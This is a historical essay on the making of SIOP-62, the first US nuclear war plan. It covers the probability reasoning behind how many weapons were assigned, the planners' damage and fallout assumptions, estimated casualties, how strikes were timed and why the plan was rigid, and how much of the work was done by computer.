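The number of weapons follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that one weapon succeeds, and suppose that each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others. One weapon fails with probability 1 − p, so n weapons all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance P that at least one succeeds is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Solving for n gives the number of weapons needed to reach a required P, where ln is the natural logarithm:

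n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

The requirement appears only in the numerator of the fraction and the quality of the weapon only in the denominator, so changing the requirement changes the number of weapons by the same proportion whether the weapons are good or bad.

During Robert McNamara's visit to Omaha in February 1961, Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told the new secretary that lowering the required chance of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force, while raising it to 99 percent would double it. York's rule follows from the way chances of failure multiply. If some number of weapons leaves one chance in ten of failure, twice as many leave one chance in a hundred, so going from 90 to 99 percent exactly doubles the force. More generally, the force needed is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted chance of failure. The natural logarithms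 of 30, 10 and 1 percent are −1.20, −2.30 and −4.61, so going from 90 to 70 percent multiplies the force by 1.20/2.30, or 0.52.

For a single target, the planner has to use whole weapons. The table uses an invented success rate of p = 0.6, with success meaning arrival at the target:

| Weapons sent | Chance that at least one arrives | Added by the last weapon | Average number arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
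| 1 | 60% | 60 points | 0.6 |
| 2 | 84% | 24 points | 1.2 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 9.6 points | 1.8 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 3.8 points | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 |

A 75 percent assurance that at least one weapon will arrive takes two weapons, and a 97 percent assurance takes four. Of the four, 2.4 arrive on average, and there is an 82 percent chance that at least two do. A planner who insists on near certainty that one weapon will arrive therefore usually gets more than one. At these odds, raising 202 aiming points from 75 to 97 percent takes 404 more weapons, more than a quarter of the 1,459 that the alert force had in October 1960.

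The table also suggests why the average assurance was so far above the minimum. For 75 percent assurance, the formula gives 1.5 weapons, so the planner sends two and gets 84 percent. A staff that never aimed above the minimum could have ended up close to the 85 percent average just by rounding up.

The calculation assumes that weapons fail independently, but often they would not. One Soviet missile could destroy several bombers on the same airfield. The planners allowed for this by "cross-targeting", assigning weapons of different types and from different places to the same target. But if intelligence had put a missile site in the wrong place, or had never found it, extra weapons would not help. In the Berlin report, the Joint Chiefs estimated that even a preemptive attack would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces, according to Unredacted. This is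 compatible with the 95 percent assurance because that figure applied to individual targets on the list, while the 42 percent was a share of the whole Soviet force, presumably including weapons that the attack would not find or catch on the ground.

### What the planners assumed about each weapon

The number of weapons also depended on p, which was largely a matter of judgment. In the ground rules that Blouin and Ingelido circulated, the planning staff promised "realistic probability factors" for every bomber and missile. For SIOP-62, planners deducted 1 percent for every 100 nautical miles that a bomber flew over unknown defenses. They deducted another 1 percent for every 100 miles of low-level flying, to cover unknown hazards, and called this the "clobber factor". They also assumed that 5 percent of bombs would be duds. After these three deductions, a bomber flying 1,000 miles over unknown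 defenses, half of that distance at low level, had an 81 percent chance of success, before planners allowed for known defenses or mechanical failure.

Planners further reduced the estimated chance of success for aircraft that could not attack in all weather, by averaging their chance in daylight and clear weather with their chance at night in bad weather. The Atlantic Command, which had carrier aircraft in this category, formally dissented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that such aircraft made up 22 percent of the force and carried 16 percent of the weapons.

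These factors had a large effect on the number of weapons required. If the planners rated a weapon's chance of success at 50 percent instead of 70, they needed 74 percent more weapons for the same assurance. The plan's average of three weapons per aiming point and its assurance of 85 percent suggest, roughly, that they rated each weapon's chance at a little under one half if they spread the weapons evenly. If they did not, the implied rating is somewhat higher.

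The Atlantic and Pacific commands' representatives at Omaha thought the method overrated the enemy and underrated American forces. In an August 1961 dispute over the weather factor, General Power answered that it was better to err on the side of pessimism. Yet for the next plan he dropped the clobber factor, because nobody could determine it accurately, and halved the deduction for unknown defenses. He kept the 5 percent deduction for dud bombs, although the committee that had studied the question recommended 2 percent.

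The first plan was too optimistic in one respect, though, because it had no specific factor for the weapons that a Soviet attack would destroy on their bases. Strategic Air Command's historian reports that a computer study completed in late 1961 found such destruction to be the largest cause of losses before launch. The complaint about excess weapons is therefore strongest for a preemptive US attack, when the bases would still be intact. After a Soviet surprise attack, many of the extra weapons might never have taken off.

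### Hiroshima and Nagasaki as test cases

Several officials asked what the planners' rules would require against a city that the United States had already destroyed. When McNamara asked at Omaha in February 1961, the planning staff said it would assign three 80-kiloton weapons to a target like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The Nagasaki bomb had a yield of 22 kilotons. York, who was also there, suggested a higher figure of one megaton in total. In November 1960, Blackburn had written that under the planners' approach it would take 300 to 500 kilotons to achieve the damage that a bomb of about 20 kilotons had done at Hiroshima.

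These figures do not all measure the same thing. Three 80-kiloton weapons were assigned partly because some might not arrive. Blackburn's figure was the explosive power that had to reach the target. It leaves out bomber reliability, so unreliable bombers cannot explain why it was 15 to 25 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The comparison of yields exaggerates the difference in destruction. The area over which blast reaches a given strength grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the yield. Although 500 kilotons is 25 times as much as 20 kilotons, it would devastate between eight and nine times the area, which is still a large difference. Admiral Harry Felt, the head of the Pacific Command, made the comparison himself and told the Joint Chiefs in January 1961 that it revealed "the extremes to which we have gone". He thought the United States could reach its objectives with far less destruction.

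The most likely explanation for Blackburn's figure is that the planners counted only blast, while fire did much of the damage at Hiroshima. Leaving out fire makes a 20-kiloton bomb look too weak to have done that damage.

### Fire, overlapping damage and weapons that missed

Burke told the Joint Chiefs in December 1960 that the criteria were "based on blast damage only". The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands wanted planners to count fire and radiation as well, since fewer weapons would then meet the same requirement. In a list of questions about the plan that October, the Navy had also asked about cumulative effects, such as fires burning longer because an explosion had destroyed a city's water pumping stations.

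Lynn Eden examined the neglect of fire damage at length in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). Burr draws on her work to warn that the planners' casualty estimates should be treated with caution. The planners regarded blast as the most destructive effect of a nuclear weapon, so they seriously underestimated what mass fires would do. Leaving out fire damage made the plan seem to need more weapons and seem likely to kill fewer people.

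A planner can reasonably argue for leaving fire out of the first calculation. If he must guarantee that a factory stops working, he may not want to rely on a fire spreading, and leaving fire out means he will err toward too many weapons rather than too few. But leaving fire out of an estimate of deaths makes the attack look less deadly than it would be.

Burke made a similar objection about weapons that missed. If the planners send four weapons and 2.4 arrive on average, 1.6 do not. Some of these never leave the ground or crash without exploding, but others explode in the wrong place. The planners scored every miss as zero in what Burke called the "box score of damage achieved", although "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Scoring a miss as zero makes sense when estimating whether a particular bomber base survives, but it understates the total damage to a country.

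A similar problem arose where two aiming points were close together, because the weapons meant for one would also damage targets around the other. In June 1961 the Atlantic Command's representative asked that the next plan take fuller account of this overlap.

### Fallout and the radiation limits

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the targeting policy limited fallout to protect American forces and allies. It also limited fallout on the satellite countries of Eastern Europe, whose people the planners assumed were not responsible for their governments and might become friendly.

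The staff checked the plan against the limits by assuming that only the largest weapon assigned to each aiming point would explode there. The full plan assigned about three weapons per aiming point, and the planners expected more than one to arrive at many of them. The staff also left out fallout from Soviet weapons and used average winds for the season, a choice that critics disputed. Burke asked for a study of worldwide contamination that included the effects of Soviet weapons. Felt warned that with some 3,400 weapons in the plan, "our weapons can be a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy".

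The sources conflict on how many weapons would have burst on the ground. A Navy memorandum of 26 October 1960, which Burr summarises, reported that the planners assumed "all surface bursts". But Strategic Air Command's historian wrote in 1964 that the planners had switched many weapons from ground bursts to air bursts to stay within the radiation limits. According to Burr, the command's earlier history of SIOP-62 also mentions a policy of minimising surface bursts in the satellite countries.

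Both accounts may be right. The Navy memorandum described fixed inputs for computer calculations five weeks before the plan was approved. Another of those inputs was an average yield of 3.8 megatons per weapon, but the totals in Burke's papers give an average of about 2.4 megatons across the whole plan. The assumption that every weapon would burst on the ground was probably a similar simplification, which planners replaced when they set the height of each burst.

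The sources also disagree about whether the plan broke the limits. When more of the SIOP-62 history became public in 2009, Burr reported that radiation from the strikes would have exceeded the "dosage limits set by JCS". According to the 1964 history, SIOP-62 stayed within the prescribed levels. That history contains the exact phrase Burr quotes, but uses it about the next plan, SIOP-63, so he may have applied a finding about SIOP-63 to SIOP-62. Blackburn complained in November 1960 that the planners had "generally ignored" the guidance on restraint in the name of military necessity, but they could have changed the heights of burst after he wrote.

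Most likely, SIOP-62 met the limits by the planners' own count, and that count was too lenient. For SIOP-63, the Joint Chiefs told the staff to add up the fallout from successive weapons. The planners then reduced yields and raised the height of bursts as far as they could, but the plan still exceeded the limits under some conditions. SIOP-63 began with about 3,400 weapons, only slightly more than SIOP-62, so the same count would probably have put SIOP-62 over the limits too.

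### Weapons, megatons and deaths

The totals changed as the staff revised the plan:

| Date | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 1960 | 1,459 weapons for 654 aiming points | – |
| 18 January 1961 | about 1,450 weapons | about 3,400 weapons |
| 28 April 1961 | 1,706 weapons for 725 aiming points | 3,240 weapons for 1,060 aiming points |
| 13 September 1961 | 1,685 weapons | 3,267 weapons |

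In April 1961 the alert force had an average of 2.4 weapons for each aiming point, and the full force had 3.1. The follow-on force added 1,534 weapons but only 335 aiming points. Even if each new aiming point took three weapons, more than 500 would be left to strike places the alert force was already attacking.

Kaplan and Rosenberg both worked from notes on Burke's papers. Kaplan puts the alert force at 2,164 megatons and the full force at 7,847, while Rosenberg puts the alert force at 2,100. Burr reports Kaplan's estimates that an attack by the alert force would kill 175 million people in the Soviet Union and China, and that the full force would kill 285 million and injure another 40 million. The papers suggest that these figures date from late 1960 or early 1961.

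The Joint Chiefs' Berlin report of June 1961 gives lower death estimates, which Unredacted lists by country. The alert force would kill about 80 million people in the Soviet Union, or 37 percent of the population. The full force would kill 108 million there and about 104 million in China. In Poland, where the Soviet Union had air defense sites, it would kill more than 2.6 million. One of the Soviet figures must be wrong, because the report gives 108 million as 54 percent of a population of 217 million, but 54 percent would be 117 million.

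Whichever is right, the Soviet and Chinese deaths come to between 212 and 221 million, at least 64 million fewer than in Burke's papers. The two estimates may have covered different periods after the attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who was working at the Pentagon, had compiled his own estimate a few weeks before the Berlin report, which included deaths in the six months after an attack. Neither official estimate is likely to have fully counted deaths from fire.

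Even the lower figures were far above those in earlier war plans. Rosenberg compared the expected death tolls in a paper for the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), a colloquium on nuclear strategy. In 1948 American planners expected an attack with 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities to kill 2.7 million people. By 1955 the expected toll in the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies was 60 million. For SIOP-62 Rosenberg used 285 million.

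### The case that the plan only met its orders

One study, by the Defense Atomic Support Agency, which advised the Pentagon on the effects of nuclear weapons, supported the planners. It examined whether the alert force would cause severe damage to industrial complexes, and compared the damage that one high-yield and one low-yield weapon would do to a given facility. According to Burr, the study concluded that the alert force would do the damage that the policy required without greatly exceeding it. The Joint Chiefs circulated this conclusion on 9 December 1960, a week after approving the plan.

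The finding is evidence against the idea that the staff simply ignored its orders and planned extra destruction of Soviet industry. But it covered only the alert force, and Burr points out that the plan often assigned several weapons to a target. The alert force could also meet the damage requirement exactly and still cause far more destruction than the country needed. Burke, Felt and others thought the requirement itself was too high, and the agency could not answer them because it took the required damage as given.

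Rosenberg was more concerned that high damage standards increased the demand for weapons. "The Origins of Overkill" (1983) describes how Eisenhower came to think the plan might be "an engine generating escalating force requirements". The number of weapons a plan requires is the number of aiming points multiplied by the weapons needed for each, and both had been rising. Rosenberg's paper for the Naval Historical Center traces the growth of the target list to August 1950, when the Joint Chiefs gave first priority to the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs. By 1955 planners had identified some 960 airfields as possible targets. In 1957, Army and Navy planners argued that SAC was also assigning more weapons to individual installations than were needed.

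Admiral Roy Johnson, who became deputy director of the planning staff in 1962, thought that SAC encouraged this. He recalled in 1980 that its officers were never satisfied with killing a target once, because overkill built up SAC's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. Johnson was a Navy officer speaking almost two decades later, and pessimistic officers could have made the same choices without considering the budget. The US arsenal nearly doubled between 1959 and 1961, to more than 23,000 weapons of all kinds. Rosenberg also attributed this growth to improved technology, which made weapons easier to produce, and to pressure from Democrats in Congress, who were accusing Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get ahead.

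The staff took the forces in SIOP-62 as given and planned to use them all, so the damage requirements could not have created those forces. But the requirements made a very large force look no larger than necessary. By York's rule, a 70 percent requirement would have taken about half the weapons for the same targets, leaving some 1,600 unused. The staff would then have had to add targets or report that it could not find a use for the remaining weapons.

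## How weapons were assigned and timed, and why the plan had to run as a whole

Once the planning staff knew where to aim and how many weapons each point needed, it had to choose a bomber or missile for every strike and set its route and minute of arrival. More than 2,000 bombers and missiles would take part, and many would cross the same parts of Soviet territory within hours of one another. To keep crews clear of one another's explosions, the planners fitted all the strikes into one timetable, in which many crews relied on what earlier crews had done.

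### Matching bombers and missiles to aiming points

The planners assigned forces in the order they would reach their targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that ballistic missiles came first, then forces launched from forward areas overseas, and then forces from the United States. The alert force received its targets before the follow-on force.

The best account of how planners matched a sortie (a single flight by an aircraft or missile) to an aiming point describes the next plan, SIOP-63. It is probably a fair guide to 1960 too, because the Pacific Command's representative complained that the staff had barely changed its methods. According to Strategic Air Command's historian, a planner picked a sortie, took an aiming point from a list arranged by priority, studied the enemy defenses along the way, and sketched a route. If the aircraft could fly the route and use the tactics it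 required, he provisionally committed the sortie and calculated its chance of arriving. If the chance was too low, he looked for improvements. If he found none, he tried a different sortie against that aiming point and looked for another target for the first one.

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist then working at the White House, gave an example of cross-targeting in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). One target, since censored, was to be attacked with a Jupiter missile, an Atlas, a Titan and three B-52 bombers.

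Kaysen also gave the planners' average chances of delivering a weapon: 63.1 percent for aircraft that could attack in any weather, 52.3 percent for missiles and 35.5 percent for other aircraft. If these averages applied to the six vehicles in his example, and each succeeded or failed independently, there was a 99.5 percent chance that at least one would get through. Kaysen warned that the figures behind such averages could be much too high or much too low.

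### Routes, arrival times and the strike timing sheet

The ground rules of 14 September 1960, which Blouin and Ingelido circulated, required planners to account for every scheduled explosion when drawing each route, to reduce an aircraft's exposure to blast, flash and radiation on the way to its target. Where two or more weapons were due on the same target, or on targets close together, planners had to separate them by enough time or distance to protect the later arrivals.

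Each command had to supply the safe separation, in time and distance, for every type of aircraft it contributed and every type of weapon in use. Kaysen listed 13 types of aircraft, eight types of bomb and nine types of missile, which makes 221 combinations of aircraft and weapon if nobody grouped similar types.

All the forces also needed a common clock. The Joint Chiefs would declare an E-hour (E for execution) in the order that began the attack, and every bomber and missile had a launch time counted from it. Planners also drew a common timing line. They used the time each aircraft was due to cross it to find conflicts between the arrivals over targets that would then follow, and to schedule the jamming of enemy radar. Every aircraft had to carry enough spare fuel to speed up, or to wait at the line, if the timetable required it.

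For SIOP-63, planners put the details of each sortie on two machine-readable cards. One held details including the vehicle, its refuelling, its weapon and its target. The other described the route, including the corridor, the entry point, the main turning points and the base where the crew would land afterwards. The staff sent the cards to the commands, whose officers turned them into flight plans from takeoff to landing. When the flight plans came back to Omaha in late May 1962, the staff entered them into a computer to resolve conflicts between arrival times.

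The staff then prepared a strike timing sheet for each bomber or missile, which recorded how and when it would reach its target. Burr concluded from the official history of SIOP-62 that the first plan was essentially a stack of these sheets.

A sheet could apparently allow for delays. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS 5056/314*, an outline of the format for SIOP-63, has tables of "free time" attached to the lists of aircraft and missile sorties. These may have been an early version of a document that crews used in the 1970s and 1980s, which Bruce Blair, a former SAC missile launch officer, described to Burr. It gave the ranges of time in which a crew could fire a missile. A crew whose missile was under repair when the war began would wait for the next open range, so that its warhead would not arrive at about the same time as another weapon.

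The ground rules also determined when commanders regained control of their forces. An aircraft stayed committed until it had attacked its assigned target or the last scheduled time for that target had passed. Nobody planned a second mission for it. Once the last scheduled strike on a target was due, the target came off the list and any commander could attack it again. Blackburn thought the regional commanders were losing control of their nuclear forces in the opening phase of a war, "regardless of pious wording". He would accept this only if the forces had a limited task they could finish quickly.

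### Rollback and corridors

To get bombers past the air defenses, the planners followed a principle that the Joint Chiefs of Staff described to Kennedy as "bomb as you go". The first weapons would fall on defenses at the edge of enemy territory. Later aircraft would bomb the defenses further in, along with their main targets. Planners called this rollback, and the area it cleared was a corridor. They also meant to weaken the defenses for some distance on either side, because ground controllers there could guide fighters into the corridor.

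The alert force was to open the corridors. In *CINCPAC Operation Plan No. 1-61*, his general war plan for the Pacific Command, Felt (1961) ordered the follow-on force to use and expand them and to attack the remaining defenses. According to Kaysen, planners believed they had to hit 835 air defense installations to reach 2,220 primary targets. The alert force had only 41 aiming points for air defenses in April 1961, so many of the 835 must have shared an aiming point with another target or waited for the follow-on force.

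Where Soviet defenses were too extensive for a corridor, bombers would fly as low as possible to avoid them. Crews who flew low needed a corridor less, although they could still benefit from one. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, received a summary of Kaysen's report signed only "W.Y.S." The summary, also called *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), put the share of weapons scheduled for low-level attack at 65 percent.

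An invented example with three sorties shows how one strike could depend on another. A missile is to destroy a fighter base on the border. A lead bomber then crosses the border there and bombs a second fighter base inland. A following bomber flies past both bases to attack a headquarters. Suppose the missile always works, and the lead bomber always destroys the inland base if it gets past the border. Any bomber has a 90 percent chance of getting past a destroyed base and a 50 percent chance of getting past a working one.

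| | Missile fired | Missile withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Lead bomber passes the border base | 90% | 50% |
| Following bomber passes the border base | 90% | 50% |
| Following bomber passes the inland base | 86% | 70% |
| Following bomber reaches the headquarters | 77% | 35% |

If officials withhold the missile, the following bomber's chance of reaching the headquarters falls by more than half. It has to pass a working base at the border, and it is more likely to face another inland because the lead bomber may never get there. With the missile, the following bomber has an 86 percent chance of getting past the inland base, which combines a 90 percent chance that the base is destroyed with a 10 percent chance that it is not (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). Without the missile, the inland base is as likely to survive as to be destroyed, which lowers the figure to 70 percent.

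A planner might instead send both bombers around the border base. At 450 knots, a detour that adds 150 nautical miles would make them 20 minutes late. The two bombers would stay clear of each other, but any other aircraft due to pass the inland base 15 minutes after the explosion would now get there 5 minutes before it. The planner would have to delay that aircraft too, and then check it against everything else on its route.

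But if officials withhold only the strike on the headquarters, the missile and the lead bomber have the same chances as before. Leaving out a strike also cannot endanger another crew. The case against omitting a target was therefore strong for air defenses near the start of a route but weak for a city at the end of one.

### What the options and withholds allowed

Before ordering an attack, the Joint Chiefs could declare an A-hour (A for alert), when the follow-on force would start to prepare. The time between A-hour and E-hour determined which of the plan's options applied. If A-hour was noon and E-hour was 6 p.m., the forces had six hours to prepare and would attack under Option 7.

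Each option was a launch timetable. Felt explained that as more bombers and missiles became ready, commanders needed a different timetable in order to launch everything available. The table shows how the number of bombers and missiles ready to launch grew with preparation time, first in Kaysen's report of 5 September 1961 and then in the Joint Chiefs' briefing eight days later:

| Preparation time | Kaysen, 16 options | Joint Chiefs of Staff, 14 options |
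|---|---|---|
| None | 874 | 1,004 |
| 1 hour | 944 | 1,099 |
| 6 hours | 1,394 | 1,658 |
| Enough to ready the whole force | 2,338 | 2,244 |

Kaysen probably had older figures, from before SAC put more of its bombers on ground alert. Felt's plan suggests that the planners dropped the two missing intermediate options, 14 and 15, and renumbered the last from 16 to 14. His table gives preparation times of 20 and 28 hours for Options 14 and 15, and has both "16" and "14" beside the option for the whole force, which his text calls Option 14. Felt also counted an Option 1A, which needed no preparation time, so his total was 15.

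A president could not get a smaller war by choosing Option 1. Felt wrote that all the forces had missions in every option and that the follow-on force would start preparing automatically at E-hour if no A-hour had come earlier. Its surviving aircraft would then take off as they became ready. Kaysen calculated that another 22 percent of the full force would have launched by the time the first bombers had been flying for six hours.

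The planners fixed the target list and its order in advance, and both were the same whether the United States struck first or retaliated. Only the ballistic missiles, about 8 percent of the bombers and missiles in Kaysen's count, had alternative targets for the two cases. More preparation time let the first launch reach further down the list, but it didn't change the list or its order.

The Joint Chiefs' guidance of August 1960 did not mention withholds, but the planners built one in. The president could leave out the strikes on any or all of the satellite countries, except the strikes on air defenses. This exception fits the logic of rollback, since bombers on their way to the Soviet Union might need a path through Eastern Europe. To spare the defenses as well, the president had to give the commanders enough notice before E-hour to alter their plans. General David Shoup, the commandant of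 the Marine Corps, had questioned China's automatic inclusion, but the Joint Chiefs did not describe any built-in withhold for China.

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs and General Power pointed to other kinds of flexibility, such as recalling bombers after launch or redirecting the follow-on force before the order to attack. The Joint Chiefs also said it would be possible to rule out direct attacks on cities, but the planners had not designed the plan for this.

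### After the alert force had launched

Commanders could launch their alert bombers before anyone had decided to attack, so that the bombers would not be caught on the ground. Under this procedure, called positive control, each crew flew to a set point outside enemy territory and went no further unless it received an authenticated order to attack.

The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that this control over the forces made it possible to hold back strikes on any category of targets. But W.Y.S. told Taylor that once the alert force had launched, selectively withholding its strikes was "not presently possible". Censors have removed most of what Kaysen wrote about holding back strikes, so the reason has to be inferred.

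Both statements can be true if officials had to choose which strikes to withhold before the bombers took off. Power wrote in 1961 that commanders could withhold four particular alert sorties, carrying 11 weapons, "at any time prior to launch of the SAC alert force", though at some risk. After launch, nobody could recall a ballistic missile, and the bomber crews were waiting for one order to go ahead. To stop some crews and send the rest on, a headquarters would have had to identify the right ones, reach them by radio and get them to accept a different order, perhaps while Soviet weapons were exploding. It would also have had to know which other bombers were relying on the strikes it was about to cancel.

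The United States could recall the whole alert force, but the bombers could not launch again for hours. Kaysen estimated that the first bombers took about six hours to reach the positive control line and, after returning, needed about eight hours on the ground before they could launch again. During that time the United States would have to rely on the follow-on force, whose targets planners had chosen assuming that the alert force had already attacked. Kaysen saw two dangers in this: the Soviet Union could gain by faking an attack, and American officials might refuse to accept that an alarm was false once their bombers were in the air.

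### Why the plan was so rigid

Rosenberg, whom Burr quotes, called SIOP-62 a "technical triumph in the history of war planning". He also called it an American Schlieffen Plan, after the inflexible plan with which Germany went to war in 1914.

The planners had a serious case for running the plan as a whole. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the follow-on force's tactics depended directly on what the earlier arrivals were expected to achieve, and that most weapons held back from the attack might not survive for later use. The second point was hard to dispute in 1961. By Kaysen's count, only 80 of the 2,258 bombers and missiles were Polaris missiles, which could hide at sea. Nearly all the others depended on bases, launch sites or surface ships that the Soviet Union could attack.

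But when the Joint Chiefs said that leaving out any category of targets would make the plan less effective, they were measuring it against the total task, which included attacks on both military targets and cities. By that standard, any omission made the plan less effective, even if it endangered no other aircraft.

One American weapon could destroy another, and this danger mainly made strikes hard to move, add or retime. Finding such conflicts takes repetitive arithmetic, which suits a computer. A force of 2,244 bombers and missiles contains more than 2.5 million pairs, although most are too far apart to endanger each other. With more computing power, the staff could have checked a revised timetable much faster.

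Computers could have helped even more with the months of work that each version of the plan required. The Joint Chiefs admitted that there was no effective way to rework the plan quickly after the order to execute it. The alternative was to prepare variations in advance, but ten groups of targets that the president could either attack or spare would produce 1,024 combinations, before counting the launch options. No staff could have worked out a timetable for each one by hand. Faster computers would still have sped up only part of the process. The planning staff's December 1960 schedule for SIOP-63 left three months between the day the commands would start writing their supporting plans and the day SIOP-63 would take effect.

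The Joint Chiefs expected a Soviet attack to disrupt communications so badly that the American response had to be simple, and they thought that too many options would cause confusion. More computing in Omaha would not have solved this problem. Admiral Parker, Power's deputy, doubted that communications would hold up in a nuclear attack and preferred to trust the commanders on the spot. A short order that named E-hour and an option would be easier to send over a damaged network, and Twining had called for automatic execution in 1959 for the same reason. This argument works best for retaliation. If the United States struck first, its communications would be intact when the president gave the order, yet the plan offered him the same target list.

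The planners also preferred a massive attack. They wanted large numbers of aircraft to converge and overwhelm the defenses, a tactic that Felt's plan called "mutual mass support". Kaysen traced the rigidity partly to beliefs widespread among military planners. They expected that whatever the United States did, the Soviet Union would launch some of its weapons and attack American cities. They thought winning meant losing less than the enemy. Some also feared that a more flexible plan would become known and weaken deterrence.

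Kaysen replied that an attack on this scale would almost certainly warn the Soviet Union, so the planners' tactics would help cause the retaliation they predicted. He was promoting a small surprise attack as an alternative, but his criticism holds even if that attack would have failed. Better computers would not have changed any of these beliefs, and could just as well have helped the staff plan a bigger attack.

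New orders did make a difference when the Joint Chiefs asked for five attack options in SIOP-63. The options differed in what they attacked, so planners had to give the same aircraft different targets in different options. The staff got no extra people for this work and finished the plan in about eight months by working longer days. It had written SIOP-62 in half that time, under guidance that did not ask for such options.

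## How much of the plan was made by computers

The Air Force had argued in June 1960 that the target list should go to an agency with powerful computers, which in practice meant SAC. Two groups of outsiders examined SAC's computing that autumn, while the planning staff was still writing SIOP-62, and both found that people were doing most of the work. Machines helped store the target files, place the aiming points and estimate damage. Officers decided what the targets were worth and drew the bombers' routes. In two important cases, they replaced the machine's answer with one they had worked out themselves.

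### The IBM 704 at Offutt

SAC headquarters used an IBM 704, a room-sized machine built from vacuum tubes. SAC's entry in *IBM 704* (1961), part of a survey of American computers by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, lists about twenty uses. Several match steps in writing a war plan: target analysis, the "determination of optimum aiming points", planned damage assessment, missile trajectories, flight planning for the airborne alert, and war gaming. Others were record-keeping, such as tracking weapons and aircraft readiness. The rest were for wartime, when the machine was to help follow the bombers in flight, work out which bases SAC had lost and plan further strikes.

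The list suggests that SAC had programs for these jobs. It is weaker evidence about SIOP-62, because it appeared after the staff had finished the plan and does not show how often SAC ran each program or whether anyone acted on the results.

The 704 handled information in "words" of 36 binary digits. A word could hold a single instruction or a whole number up to about 34 billion. The largest memory IBM offered for the machine held 32,768 words. If each target's location, category and point values took up six words, the 3,729 installations in SIOP-62 would have filled about two-thirds of that space. The 78,000 entries in the Bombing Encyclopedia would not have fitted. Files of that size stayed on magnetic tape, and the machine read them in batches.

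A 704 could carry out about 40,000 simple instructions a second, which was fast enough for much of the arithmetic in a war plan. If a program needed 50 instructions to check one pair of bombers or missiles for a timing conflict, it could have checked all 2.5 million pairs in the full force in less than an hour. People would have needed far longer to write the program and put the flight plans onto cards.

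Computer programs were scarce even at Air Force headquarters in Washington. Kenneth Johnson's *Developments in Air Targeting: Progress and Future*, the last article in Clinard's series, reports that target analysts there had made more than 200 requests to have their files processed by machine. Of these, existing programs could handle about 65, programmers were working on seven more, and 128 were waiting. Clinard added that the larger machines served many offices, so analysts could not always get time on them.

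SAC later acquired an IBM 7090, which used transistors and was much faster. The film library CriticalPast has footage of its inauguration, catalogued under 1962. The head of the Air Weather Service cuts the ribbon and presses the start button, so weather forecasting was probably one of the computer's main jobs. If the date is right, the 7090 came too late for SIOP-62, though it may have been in time to check flight plans for SIOP-63.

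### The Air Force's battle and damage models

Air Force headquarters also ran large programs it called models. One of them, the Air Battle Model, was a war game. Analysts entered each side's forces and plans and the conditions of the fighting, and the program calculated how far each side had carried out its plan after a given time. Its output included a list of ground zeros, the points where weapons had exploded.

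Operators then fed this list into a second program, which Johnson calls the Damage Assessment Model. According to Clinard, it calculated the chance of blast damage to some 9,000 targets, the radiation from weapons that burst on the ground, and the casualties in 40,000 geographic "cells". One run took between 700,000 and 900,000 computations. Programmers later added rules for deciding whether a damaged installation could still operate. Analysts used the results to estimate what the enemy would still have.

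The models could compare attacks only after somebody had designed them. The models also needed figures that nobody had. Johnson mentions analysts who had to estimate how many tons of pumps and compressors each branch of the Soviet forces would need in a build-up for war. He thought they could take comfort in how easily they could rerun a problem with a different number. When people argued over an input, one officer liked to answer, "You don't like our figure? Give me one of yours; I'll use it."

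This technique, called sensitivity analysis, shows which disagreements matter. Suppose a planner needs a 75 percent chance that at least one weapon will succeed, and each weapon has a 60 percent chance before he allows for duds. Two weapons are enough whether he assumes that 2 percent or 5 percent of weapons are duds. But if he cuts the chance of success from 60 to 36 percent to allow for bad weather, he needs four, so only the weather factor is worth arguing about in this example.

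But no number of computer runs can show whether the required 75 percent is sensible, because that depends on what the attack is for. Johnson himself called the human analyst "the keystone of the effort".

### Two investigations in the autumn of 1960

The Navy's inquiry came first. On 12 October Admiral Blackburn asked about data processing in a list of questions about the planning staff's methods, then prompted an investigation of SAC's computing. The resulting memorandum, dated 26 October, concluded that "computers are used by SAC for less than 5% of the targeting function". According to Burr's summary, it went through the process step by step and showed how much data the staff had to handle by hand. The Navy decided that SAC had greatly exaggerated what its computers could do.

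The memorandum also listed numbers that the staff had fixed before the machine started, including an average yield of 3.8 megatons per weapon. Because the program gave every weapon the same yield and assumed that each would explode on the ground, it could not help anyone choose between a large bomb and a small one or decide the height of burst. Officers must have made both choices in some other way.

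The fixed yield could also have affected where the weapons were aimed. The distance at which blast reaches a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield, so the blast from a 3.8-megaton weapon reaches about 17 percent further than that from a 2.4-megaton weapon, roughly the average in the finished plan. If the machine chose an aiming point for the larger weapon and the planners sent the smaller one, an installation near the edge of the larger weapon's blast radius might survive. The planners could have avoided this by sending their largest weapons to the most widely spread groups of targets, or by sending more weapons.

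Kistiakowsky visited Omaha on 3–5 November with George Rathjens from his own staff and Herbert Scoville, the head of scientific intelligence at the CIA. In its briefings, the planning staff emphasised the plan's objectivity and its use of machine calculations. Kistiakowsky agreed in his covering note to Eisenhower that the planning staff was "making extensive use of computers". In his attached comments, however, he dismissed the machine calculations and the point system behind them as "of very secondary importance", because so much depended on judgment.

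He also doubted the quality of the computing. He wrote that some uses of the machines "may be unsound" and that the programming could be improved. He recommended bringing in more competent people, for example from the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon body that analysed weapons and strategy. He found the logic of the procedure for assigning forces to aiming points "not wholly clear".

His most damaging finding was that two "very important aspects of the plan" were worked out on the machines and then redone by judgment, "so that the machine calculations are in effect not used". Censors have removed the passage that identified them. The sentence comes soon after he describes how the staff assigned forces, so force assignment was probably one of the two.

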